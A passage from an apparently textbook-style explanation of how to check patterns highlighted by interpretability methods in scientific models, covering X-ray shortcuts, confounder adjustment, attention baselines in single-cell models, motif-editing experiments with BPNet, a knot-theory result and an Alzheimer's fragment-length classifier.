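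### Whether a heatmap reveals a shortcut nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues had a strong suspicion before they drew any heatmaps. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when researchers have no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images that the model had placed in other classes. A model counted as relying on the signal if this moved more than 85 per cent of those images into the class that had carried the signal in training, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

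When an image contained the tag or the stripes, heatmaps could show that the model relied on them, but the background blur was harder to detect. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag also has no reason to pick out images that have one. On images without the signal, the explanations from the two kinds of model were too similar to give a clear warning, as expected when there is nothing to highlight. Some heatmaps also marked the signal for models that ignored it.

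The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, some saw scores for how much the model used named concepts, and some saw only the predictions. None of the explanations helped people find a shortcut if they hadn't been told that shortcuts were possible. Among those who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. Classifying dog breeds is very different from medical diagnosis, and a radiologist might notice a strange highlight that a layperson would miss, but only if the image contains the shortcut.

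*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do so. However, a person looking at a heatmap may not see information that a suitable algorithm could find in it.

A highlight in the right part of the body may not make a shortcut unlikely. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the attribution by its share of the image, so an evenly spread heatmap scores 1. For the older, convolutional type of network, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every hospital, for both right and wrong positive findings. Using this score to separate right from wrong findings gave an AUROC of 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi.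 The distance between the model's output and its threshold separated them better at each site, with AUROCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

The relation even changed direction between hospitals: among findings of similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often correct in Hanoi. Using the heatmap therefore made an error detector tuned at the original hospital perform worse in Hanoi. The concentration score is coarse, since it counts a highlight on the heart as "chest" even when the finding is in the lung. A finer score might do better, but the peak of the convolutional network's heatmap fell on the finding in only 57.5 per cent of the Stanford benchmark cases, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists marking the same images.

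### Matching and adjusting

If the researcher has recorded a rival, she can compare people who are alike in it. In the leukaemia study, she would compare responders with non-responders whose samples waited equally long. With several rivals, exact matches run out quickly, and she can instead fit a regression that includes them:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b_0+b_1\,(\text{activity of }G)+b_2\,(\text{hours of delay})$$

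P is the probability that a patient responds. The coefficient b₁ estimates how the log odds of response change with G among patients with the same delay. If b₁ shrinks towards zero when she adds the delay to the model, the delay accounts for much of the original association.

When an association is adjusted for possible confounders, its size matters more than its statistical significance. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* (Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a study of 88 patients whose melanoma had spread to the brain. Several features of their MRI scans were associated with survival, but the leading one lost its statistical significance after adjustment for other variables, although the trend was similar. The other variables could have explained part of the association, or 88 patients could have been too few to estimate several coefficients at once. Reporting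 only that the feature was "no longer significant" doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Adjustment fails completely when the rival explanation and the outcome always vary together. The original COVID-19 collection had no positive X-rays from the American hospital, so there were no patients to match, and no regression could have separated the hospital's effect from the disease's. Adjustment also works poorly if the record is crude. "Same day" and "next day" hide large differences in delay, and the effect of any differences the record misses remains in b₁.

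Adjusting for a variable can also do harm. Pneumonia lowers blood oxygen, so matching patients on oxygen would remove part of the real difference between those with the disease and those without it. The researcher should adjust for things that could have produced the association by another route, but not for consequences of the disease. She can't distinguish the two using statistics alone and has to know how the measurements arose.

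### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that removes the claimed cause of a result but leaves a rival cause in place. If the result still looks positive, the rival cause is producing it. The invented hospital could train a new network on X-rays with the whole chest blacked out. This removes every sign of pneumonia, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 must come from the borders. The black area has to be the same shape in every image, because an outline traced around each patient's lungs would carry information.

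The leukaemia laboratory could split blood samples from healthy volunteers, freeze one half at once and leave the other overnight. Any consistent difference in G between the halves comes from the delay. If G doesn't differ, the laboratory can rule out the delay as an explanation. This experiment needs no leukaemia patients.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies a similar idea to whole data sets. The "detectives" are networks that respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative cases in a collection, a model could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The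 method can rule out only properties for which someone has built a detective, and when it finds a shortcut, a perturbation test is still needed to establish whether a model uses it.

### Comparing with the simplest baseline

Sometimes the competing explanation is so simple that nobody thought to test it, as with attention in single-cell models. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists want to map these connections. The argument is that if a model attends strongly to gene A when it processes gene B, A may regulate B.

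*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this against experiments in which other researchers had silenced genes one at a time. The main data set covers more than 640,000 cells of the leukaemia cell line K562. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention weights and checked whether the genes whose activity had changed were near the top. Kendiukhov took the weights from layer 13, chosen beforehand because it had done best on brain tissue, and compared them with two much simpler methods. One used the ordinary correlation between the silenced gene and each other gene. The other used only each candidate gene's average activity, its variance and the share of cells in which it went undetected.

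| Ranking of candidate genes (AUROC) | K562 cells | Retinal cells (RPE1) |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| The three single-gene facts combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three facts | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Ranking candidate genes by variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenter silenced, so the ranking contains no information about which gene regulates which. It still easily outperforms attention, probably because genes that vary a lot between cells tend to appear changed in almost any experiment. An attention AUROC of 0.70 looks like evidence of regulation only if the reader assumes that a ranking with no regulatory information would score 0.5.

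The abstract's range of 0.81 to 0.88 for the single-gene baselines is correct, but in K562 it comes from 151 silenced genes, while the attention score comes from 280. The last two rows of the table are better evidence because they use the same gene pairs with and without attention. They also show whether attention adds anything to the simple facts, which is more useful to know. Kendiukhov then compared each changed gene with unchanged genes of similar average activity, variance and detection rate. Attention's AUROC fell to 0.61 in K562 and 0.57 in the retinal cells. The drop matters especially in the retinal cells, where attention had beaten correlation by 0.09 and someone who compared only those two would have judged attention a success.

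Kendiukhov's ablation of Geneformer's attention heads is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, and switched off the best ones. Removing the top 50 did not significantly change the AUROC (0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposed regulatory heads play no causal part in the prediction. But the AUROC appears to be computed from the attention weights of layer 13, which later layers can't affect. The heads that match TRRUST best are concentrated in late layers, so removing many of them could not have changed the score, whereas the random heads include early ones that could. Another result in the preprint fits this reading, since removing every head in layer 14 gave exactly the original AUROC. Kendiukhov checked that the ablations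 altered the network's output, but that doesn't help if the score isn't computed from the output.

The baseline comparison doesn't depend on the ablation, but it has limits, which Kendiukhov acknowledges. Silencing a gene also causes indirect changes, so even a perfect map of direct regulation would not predict them all. Kendiukhov also had no positive control, a method known to recover true regulatory links from such data, which would have shown that the test can detect success.

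The models may also encode more about regulation than these attention scores reveal. For 7 of 18 regulatory genes tested separately, the scores for individual links were reliably better than chance. Attention matched databases of proteins that bind to each other in early layers and databases of regulation in late layers. Kendiukhov reports that grouping similar cells before scoring the links improved the match with TRRUST up to 1.85-fold, but the methods section describes correlations within each group, so it is unclear how far that gain concerns attention. The preprint suggests looking for regulatory knowledge in other parts of the network, or training models on the results of silencing experiments.

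### Removing a bias from nucleosome data

Attribution has had more success with models that take DNA sequence as input, but the first patterns it highlights may still come from the measuring method. Cells wrap their DNA around spools of protein, forming nucleosomes. To map them, biologists use an enzyme called MNase to digest the exposed DNA between the spools, then sequence the fragments that survive. MNase cuts some sequences more readily than others, so a network trained to predict the fragments from the DNA learns this cutting bias along with the sequence patterns that affect where nucleosomes form. Every laboratory that uses MNase will reproduce the same bias.

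*Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution method called PISA that helps untangle such data. Many attribution analyses add up a DNA letter's effects over a whole stretch of output. PISA keeps them separate, so a biologist can see which letters influence the measurement at a single position and how far their influence reaches. If the enzyme is responsible for an influence, one would expect it to stay close to the cut.

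To remove the bias, the team estimated the enzyme's preferences from the symmetry between the two ends of a nucleosome and trained one network on those preferences alone. They then combined it with a second network that could learn what the enzyme's preferences didn't explain. According to *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), a summary from the team's own Stowers Institute, the corrected model revealed previously hidden sequence features linked to nucleosome positions and the genome's three-dimensional folding.

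The correction depends on an accurate estimate of MNase's sequence bias. Nucleosomes also favour some sequences over others, so overestimating the enzyme's bias would remove real nucleosome signal along with the artefact. Maps made without MNase could reveal such an error, because they would not share its bias.

### Why agreement with known biology is weak confirmation

Researchers often check whether the genes they have highlighted cluster in a known pathway. Suppose 8 of 100 highlighted genes belong to a pathway that contains 200 of the 20,000 human genes. On average, only one would be expected by chance, and the probability of 8 or more is about 1 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that any of the 20,000 genes could have been highlighted. If the study measured only 2,000 genes that are active in blood, and 160 of them belong to the pathway, 8 would be expected on average by chance alone.

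The calculation also treats the 100 genes as independent draws. Genes in a pathway often rise and fall together, so if one differs between the groups by chance, the others probably do too. A permutation null that includes the pathway test accounts for this, but it can't detect a confounder. Cells left overnight may switch on a set of stress genes, and the pathway test would then identify a real, well-studied pathway that is linked to the drug only because of the courier.

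Annotations can also come from the same kind of data as the highlights. STRING, a widely used database of protein associations, uses correlated gene activity as one kind of evidence for a link. A model trained on gene activity learns many of the same correlations, so its highlights will tend to match such links whether or not either gene regulates the other. True and false highlights then match at nearly the same rate, so a match barely changes the probability that a highlight is true.

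Kendiukhov tested for this circularity by keeping only the 58 per cent of TRRUST's links that the database labels as activation or repression, on the view that these rest on direct experiments. The average AUROC for individual regulatory genes hardly changed, falling from 0.692 to 0.682, so the agreement with known regulation doesn't seem to come from circular entries. But attention still added nothing to predictions of the effects of silencing a gene.

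Wu and Chen review studies in which scores from medical images correlate with the number of CD8 T cells in a tumour. These are immune cells that can kill cancer cells. Scar tissue, swelling or changes in blood vessels can produce similar images, so the correlation may not mean that a score reflects T cells. The scores also can't distinguish working T cells from exhausted ones. Wu and Chen would make claims about mechanism only for image features that researchers have linked to tissue or molecular measurements in independent data.

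## Testing the pattern by experiment or proof

Suppose gene G is still associated with drug response after the researcher has ruled out the courier and every other rival explanation on her list. She can't yet say that G makes leukaemia cells resistant, because some gene she never measured may raise the activity of G and, separately, protect the cells from the drug. Matching and adjustment only account for recorded variables.

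An experiment also accounts for factors she hasn't measured, such as the activity of another gene. She randomly divides a batch of leukaemia cells in two, silences G in one half, and puts the other half through the same procedure with a reagent that silences nothing. Because the split is random, the unmeasured gene is about equally active in both halves. If the drug then kills clearly more of the cells with G silenced, the unmeasured gene can't explain the difference.

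Geneticists face the same problem when they compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a letter that does nothing can be associated with the disease because it sits near one that matters. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* that such an association rarely identifies the responsible letter or the gene it acts on. If two letters always occur together, even a study of a million people can't separate their effects, but researchers can do so by editing only one of the letters in a cell.

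An attribution is only about the model, so a DNA letter highlighted with a neural network still needs to be tested. In *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing models on species and varieties held out of training, then testing selected predictions by perturbation.

### Matching the test to the highlight

The experiment has to change the thing that the model highlighted and as little else as possible.

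| Highlighted pattern | Intervention | Suitable control | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in DNA | Reporter assay on a copied fragment | Same-sized change elsewhere in the fragment | Whether the position matters in its normal place |
| Position in DNA | Base editing in living cells | Same-sized edit at a similar, unhighlighted site | Whether it matters in other types of cell |
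| Gene | Knockdown | Knockdown of an unhighlighted gene with similar activity | Whether blocking the gene would help a patient |
| Amino acid in a protein | Replacing it and measuring the protein's function | Replacing an unhighlighted amino acid that is similarly buried or exposed | Whether it does the job itself or only holds the protein in shape |
| Chemical substructure | Making and testing analogues without it | Analogues changed by a similar amount elsewhere | Whether the compound is safe and effective in people |
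| Mathematical relation | Proof or counterexample | None needed | Cases outside the theorem's conditions |

A reporter assay places a short piece of DNA next to a gene whose product is easy to measure, such as a glowing protein. The researcher puts both into cells and compares the glow with and without the mutation. One experiment can test thousands of pieces, but it tests them outside their chromosomes, so it may miss the influence of packaging and contacts with distant DNA. Base editing changes a DNA letter in its normal place in the chromosome, but it is slower, can make only some of the possible changes, and sometimes also alters a neighbouring letter.

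Knockdown reduces the amount of a gene's RNA in cells. The reagent may also affect other genes, so the researcher should try two or three reagents that target different parts of G. She can then add back a version of G that the reagents don't target. If resistance returns, an effect on another gene is unlikely to explain why it was lost.

Even a well-run knockdown can test the wrong claim. Ang and colleagues mention FTO, where disease-associated variants turned out to act through regulatory DNA on other, distant genes. A laboratory that silenced FTO because it was the gene nearest to a highlighted variant would learn something about FTO but little about the variant.

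In mathematics, the strong claim is that a relation holds for every object of a certain kind. A proof can establish this, and a single counterexample can refute it. Mathematicians have no experiment equivalent to silencing a gene, because they can't change one property of a knot while holding the rest fixed.

### Designing the experiment

Suppose a model highlights 400 short stretches of DNA in a cell line, and its predictions imply that mutating any of them would lower the expression of a nearby gene (the amount of RNA the cell makes from it). A laboratory mutates 40 of these sites, chosen at random, and expression falls as predicted at 24. This may be weak evidence for the pattern, because mutating almost any DNA near an active gene might have the same effect.

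The laboratory therefore also mutates 40 sites that the model didn't highlight, and 6 of them respond. The difference between 60 and 15 per cent is 45 percentage points, with an approximate 95 per cent interval of

$$0.45\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{40}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{40}}$$

or about 26 to 64 points. Highlighted sites are much more likely to affect expression than the controls.

If 20 of the controls had responded and the highlighted sites had done just as well as before, the difference would have been 10 points, with an interval from about −12 to 32. There would then be no good evidence that the model picks out sites that matter more than others. The result wouldn't show that the highlights are useless either, since an advantage of 30 points would still fit the data. If the true difference were 10 points, the laboratory would need nearly 400 sites in each group for an 80 per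 cent chance of detecting it.

The six responding controls could be real regulatory sites that the model missed, or they could be false positives from a noisy measurement. To find out, the laboratory can put more cells through the editing procedure without changing any DNA. If about 15 per cent of these samples also seem to respond, noise explains the control responses and some of the highlighted ones. In that case, assuming the assay catches every real effect, about 21 of the 40 highlighted sites are real regulatory sites, and about three of the other 19 respond by accident.

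The controls have to resemble the highlighted sites in every way that could affect expression, apart from the highlight. They should be equally close to active genes, in equally accessible DNA, and receive mutations of the same size. Mutations in tightly packed DNA far from any gene rarely change expression, so almost any model would look good against controls chosen there. The strictest control is a site that contains the right sequence but that the model scores low. If those sites respond as often as the highlighted ones, a simple text search for the sequence would have found responsive sites as well as the network did.

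Before the experiment, the laboratory should decide which direction of change it expects and how large a change must be to count, and it should apply the same rule to highlighted sites and controls. Counting changes in both directions would roughly double the false alarms from random noise. The person who measures expression and decides which failed samples to discard shouldn't know which sites the model highlighted. A colleague can number the samples and keep the key until the results are final.

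The highest-scoring sites are the most likely to work, but a laboratory that tests only the top ten learns little about the other 390, even if nine of the ten respond. From the random sample of 40, it can estimate that about 60 per cent of the whole list would respond, with an interval from 45 to 75 per cent. A compromise is to draw ten sites at random from each quarter of the ranking. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) uses this kind of sampling for tests inside a model, with 250 examples of a DNA motif from each quarter of the range of match scores. The same scheme would work in laboratory experiments, with fewer examples.

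Finally, the laboratory should count each site as one test of the highlights. If it grows three colonies of cells for each of 40 edits, it has 40 tests, not 120. Sites next to the same gene aren't fully independent either, because anything unusual about that gene affects them all.

### Editing the motifs that BPNet highlighted

In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) used living cells to test a pattern highlighted in a neural network. Transcription factors are proteins that help control genes by binding DNA, usually at short sequences called motifs. The team trained a network called BPNet to read 1,000 letters of DNA and predict, letter by letter, where four of these proteins bind in mouse embryonic stem cells. An attribution method scored each letter's contribution to the predictions, and a clustering program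 grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs. The final map had 241,005 highlighted motif instances in 147,974 regions.

The team then used the model to find out how motifs affect each other. They inserted one motif into random DNA, added a second at various distances, and recorded the change in predicted binding. A motif for the protein Sox2 raised the predicted binding of another protein, Nanog, but a Nanog motif had little effect on Sox2's. Nanog's predicted binding also rose and fell with distance, peaking about every 10.5 letters, which is roughly one turn of the DNA helix.

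These were still claims about the model, so the team tested them in cells. They chose a region with one Sox2 motif and one Nanog motif about 120 letters apart. They used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change two letters in one motif or the other, grew three independent colonies for each edit, and measured binding again.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters of the Sox2 motif | Lost at the motif | Almost gone nearby, and reduced at the Nanog motif |
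| Two letters of the Nanog motif | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, and reduced around it |

All four results matched the model's predictions. Sox2 binding did not change after the Nanog edit, which is especially useful because it shows that editing this region doesn't disturb everything that binds there. Binding at known enhancers elsewhere in the genome also stayed the same, so the edits hadn't disturbed the cells in general. The region is on chromosome 10, which the team used for training, so a good prediction for unedited cells would be weak evidence, but the edited sequences were not in the training data.

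The experiment supports the causal claim that changing these letters in this region changes which proteins bind. It is much weaker evidence about the other motif instances, because the team edited only one region and chose it for its clear Nanog pattern. Both reported edits were in highlighted motifs, so the experiment doesn't show how often edits at unhighlighted sites would also change binding. The team also measured binding, not gene expression, and a protein can bind without affecting any gene.

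The experiments tested the 10.5-letter rule less directly than the one-way effect of Sox2 on Nanog, because neither edit changed the distance between two motifs. Breaking the Nanog motif did weaken the regularly spaced binding around it, as predicted. A more direct test would be to insert five letters between two motifs, which would turn one to the opposite side of the helix and should weaken Nanog's binding. Inserting ten or eleven letters should largely restore it. As other evidence for the rule, Avsec and colleagues report that Nanog motifs in the mouse genome tend to lie at multiples of about 10.5 letters from each other, and that the original binding measurements show the same spacing.

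However, a distance between two motifs can be common in the genome whether or not it helps proteins bind. When the team listed the most common exact distances, 83 per cent of the top 1 per cent came from remnants of ancient viruses. These remnants had copied themselves around the genome with their motifs already in place, so the distances were common because of shared ancestry.

### When the instrument confirms its own artefact

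An experiment can also go wrong by repeating the bias that produced the highlight. DNase-I, an enzyme that biologists use to find exposed DNA, cuts some sequences more often than others, as MNase does. *ChromBPNet*, which describes a relative of BPNet, shows a region where the uncorrected model's attributions highlighted the sequences that DNase-I tends to cut. After correction for this bias, they highlighted motifs for two DNA-binding proteins, CTCF and ZBTB7A.

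Suppose a laboratory had edited one of the spurious letters and measured the cells with DNase-I again. The enzyme would have cut the new sequence differently, and the signal would have changed, probably as the uncorrected model predicted. Even with a real intervention, good controls and a blinded analyst, the experiment would have confirmed an artefact. It is therefore best to measure the result with a method that doesn't share the original instrument's bias. Avsec and colleagues used the same binding assay for training and testing, but they also gave BPNet a control measurement during training so that it wouldn't learn the assay's biases.

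### Cheaper checks on many motifs

Editing sites one at a time is slow, so researchers also compare highlighted motifs with existing laboratory results. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a public database of binding motifs, includes a collection from BPNet models trained on human data. Its curators checked that independent test-tube evidence supported the motifs, and kept 353 patterns for 240 proteins. A match shows that the protein can bind the sequence, but not that any particular copy of the sequence does something in a cell. The collection also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out the motifs that failed the checks.

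Removing the protein is another option. Avsec and colleagues used earlier data from cells that had lost Oct4 or Sox2, and found that the regions where DNA became less accessible contained more of BPNet's top-ranked motifs than of the top-ranked motifs from two older programs. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* (2026), which also uses BPNet, draws on measurements of newly made RNA from a cell line in which a drug can switch off a gene. Removing a protein is a real intervention, but it affects all the protein's binding sites at once. A gene may respond because of a different site, or because the missing protein controlled another gene that acts on the first.

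Tests inside a model take even fewer resources and are easy to mistake for laboratory work. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax* describes experiments on 138 pairs of motifs in models of 189 cell types, with each result averaged over 100 sequences and five versions of the model. These experiments provide thorough evidence about how the models behave. Zhao and colleagues consider independent and experimental validation still limited in plants, although some laboratories have built and tested promoters (the DNA where reading of a gene begins) designed with the help of a model.

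### A working antibiotic and its highlighted substructure

In chemistry, an experiment can succeed without testing the highlighted pattern. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds. For promising compounds, they searched for a "rationale", a piece of the molecule that the model would score as active on its own. This resembles the sufficiency test described earlier, with atoms in place of words.

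The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the structural classes that the rationales suggested, and one class worked against bacteria resistant to standard antibiotics, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*. It also reduced the number of bacteria in mice with infected skin or thighs.

The mouse experiments are evidence about the compounds, but they don't show which atoms matter. They would be just as convincing if the molecules had been chosen at random. The enrichment bears more directly on the rationales, but it is an association among tested compounds. If compounds with a rationale also had higher predicted activity than those without one, the enrichment might only show that the model predicts well. A fairer comparison would use compounds with equal predicted activity, some with the rationale and some without.

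Chemists can test whether the rationale causes a compound's activity by making analogues. Starting from an active compound, they might make 30 versions with a small change inside the rationale and 30 with an equally small change elsewhere. If 4 of the first group and 21 of the second still kill the bacteria, the rationale matters more than the rest of the molecule. If about 12 of each do, the rationale was probably wrong, though the original compound still works and may still become a drug.

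An analogue may lose activity because the change damaged the part that attacks the bacterium, or because it stopped the molecule from dissolving or entering the cell. Chemists can measure how well each analogue dissolves and how much of it gets into the cell. Without these measurements, they know that activity depends on the substructure, but not why.

### From a highlighted relation to a theorem about knots

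A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent but not cut. Some invariants come from geometry, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others from algebra, such as the signature, a whole number. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

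They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric invariants. On knots held out of training, the network was right 78 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 25 per cent, and its error was never more than 2. They then averaged the size of the gradient for each input over many knots. Three inputs stood out, all describing the geometry close to the knot: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a number λ. A new network given only these three did about as well as the original.

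The mathematicians combined the three into one quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. A linear model using the slope alone also reached 78 per cent. Once they had found the right quantity, they no longer needed a neural network to see the pattern. Their first conjecture was that constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that every hyperbolic knot (the most common kind) satisfies

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|<c_1\,\text{vol}+c_2$$

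where σ is the signature and vol is the volume.

The conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it, including one of about 1.7 million knots and another of about a million random knots. The team found counterexamples among nearly 36,000 knots that they constructed from repeated braids to break the conjecture.

Random sampling was unlikely to reveal this. If a million random knots contain no exception, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million knots drawn this way are exceptions. That would be overwhelming evidence in medicine, but a single exception disproves a conjecture about every knot, and the exceptions may all belong to a family that random sampling almost never produces. Davies and colleagues note that their method's findings hold only for the distribution that supplied the examples, and suggest deliberately sampling where counterexamples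 are likely.

For the repair they returned to the attribution scores. One of the next highest inputs was the injectivity radius, inj, which measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes at its tightest point. With it they proved that some constant c satisfies

$$|2\sigma-\text{slope}|\le c\,\text{vol}\cdot\text{inj}^{-3}$$

for every hyperbolic knot. When inj is 1, the gap on the left can be at most c times the volume. When inj is 0.1, the limit is a thousand times looser, which leaves room for the knots that broke the first version. The radius is seldom very small, so the limit is usually tight enough to be useful.

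The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would be true even if the gradients had been noise and the mathematicians had guessed well. Checking the attribution further would therefore add no support for the theorem. The attribution saved the mathematicians time by directing them to a few of the many invariants they could have studied.

The same paper contains a relation that passed every test but remained unproved. Each pair of permutations has a graph and a polynomial, and a conjecture about 40 years old holds that the graph determines the polynomial even without the labels on its edges. One kind of edge appeared in the highlighted parts of these graphs more often than expected, which led the team to prove a formula that splits the graph along those edges. Finding those edges requires the labels, so the formula didn't settle the conjecture. Further tests suggested that every split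 of the same general type gives the right polynomial. The team confirmed this for about three million graphs and more than 130,000 larger ones, but still called it a conjecture.

### What a failed experiment shows

A counterexample disproves a mathematical claim as written, but a failed laboratory experiment seldom disproves a pattern, because the experiment may have missed a real effect. For example, if a researcher mutates a highlighted site and expression doesn't change, the site may still affect expression.

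If mutating a highlighted site has no effect, the experimenter may have used the wrong cells. Ang and colleagues note that regulatory variants can act only in certain tissues, at certain stages of development or in response to a stimulus. A site that responds to infection will appear to do nothing in healthy cells. It makes sense to start with the cell type and conditions used to produce the training data, and to include a site that other laboratories have already shown to work there. If mutating that known site has no effect either, something is wrong with the experiment.

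Other sites may also have compensated for the mutated one. Avsec and colleagues suggest that extra motifs can buffer the loss of one, and about half of the regions in their study had three or more highlighted motifs. Mutating two sites together can reveal such compensation. If each mutation alone lowers expression by 3 per cent and both together lower it by 50, the sites are backups for each other. The model may even have predicted almost no change, in which case seeing none agrees with it. Running the model on each mutated sequence before the experiment takes seconds and shows what it predicts.

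Low statistical power is another explanation for finding no effect, and often a likely one. Suppose a mutation lowers expression by 25 per cent of normal, but colonies of identical cells vary with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Comparing three mutated colonies with three normal ones will usually miss the effect, and comparing twelve of each will detect it only about half the time. The confidence interval for the change is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. An interval from −5 to +4 per cent rules out a 25 per cent drop, while one from −50 to +40 is too wide to rule out a large change in either direction. The researcher should also sequence the cells to check how many carry the mutation, since an edit that reached only a fifth of them can't have had much effect.

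The last possibility is that the highlighted pattern is false. A negative result is stronger evidence of this when the experiment has more power. Suppose a site has an even chance of being real and the assay has a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent. If the assay detects 60 per cent of real effects, a negative result lowers the probability that the site is real from 0.5 to 0.32. If it detects 95 per cent, the probability falls to about 0.06.

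A researcher could also use these explanations to defend any hypothesis indefinitely, since there is always another type of cell to try. She can prevent this by deciding in advance which follow-up experiments she will run and what result would make her drop the causal claim about the site. She should drop that claim for the original cells if the mutation has no effect in them, despite a working positive control, a confirmed edit and enough colonies, and if mutating the likely backups as well changes nothing. The model may still rely on the site, and the site may still help to predict expression.

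## Two verifications followed from start to finish

Published highlights seldom go through more than one or two of these checks, but two studies from 2026 applied several. In one, a pattern in blood DNA that helped a model detect Alzheimer's disease held up in a small group of new people. In the other, the genes that a model's attention highlighted for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) failed most of the study's checks. Neither study included a laboratory experiment, so neither can support a causal claim.

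### What the Alzheimer's classifier used

When cells die, pieces of their DNA end up in the blood. Enzymes cut DNA most easily between nucleosomes, so many of the pieces are about 167 letters long, the length wrapped around one nucleosome plus a short linker. The pieces also carry methyl groups, chemical tags whose pattern differs between types of cell. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained Pleiades, a network with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and its methyl groups. It then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, and patients and controls were similar in age and sex.

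Goodfire's January 2026 post *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how that classifier works. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, did the work with Prima Mente. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and used gradients to score the features it found. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragment. The team had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length.

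This supports the reliance claim, but not firmly. A feature that correlates with length may be responding to something that varies with length, such as the number of methyl groups, since a longer fragment has room for more of them. The researchers could separate the two with a perturbation test, by selecting fragments so that patients and controls have the same spread of lengths, leaving the methylation unchanged, and measuring how far the classifier's AUROC falls. Goodfire reports no such test.

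The team also found that Pleiades represents fragments of increasing length along a U-shaped curve. They took unusual curvature as a sign that the model treats certain lengths as special. But the post describes 167 letters as a minimum of curvature in one passage and as a peak in another, so the curve's shape adds little evidence.

### From 2,478 measures to 11

Next, the team tried to replace the network with simple measures of fragment length. They took 354 regions of the genome whose methylation distinguishes four cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. In each region they computed seven measures, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They resampled the training group with replacement 100 times and kept the measures selected in at least 90 of the resamples. They used the 11 remaining measures as inputs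 to a logistic regression.

A measure can survive 90 per cent of resamples by luck, because all the resamples come from the same 81 people. If it separates those people by chance, it will also do so in most of the resamples. Suppose each resample selects every measure with an ordinary p-value below 0.05 (the post doesn't give the rule). An irrelevant measure then survives if its p-value in the full group is below about 0.001, and about three of 2,478 irrelevant measures would do so on average. Measures from the same region overlap heavily, so chance survivors would tend to cluster, and many studies would have none while a few had perhaps ten. A permutation null would show how unusual 11 survivors are, but Goodfire reports none. At this point the measures are stable within one group of people, but some of them may still be noise.

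The 11 measures came from all four cell types, which the team took to suggest that both brain and immune cells are involved. But all the candidates came from those four types, and if each type supplied a quarter of them, 11 measures picked at random would include all four types 83 per cent of the time. Some of the regions also lie near known Alzheimer's risk genes. This is weak support too, because the team started from regions linked to relevant cells, and they say the regions' role in the disease needs further investigation.

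### Testing on 25 new people

The independent cohort was 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. The team applied the same selection procedure to methylation measures and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
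| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
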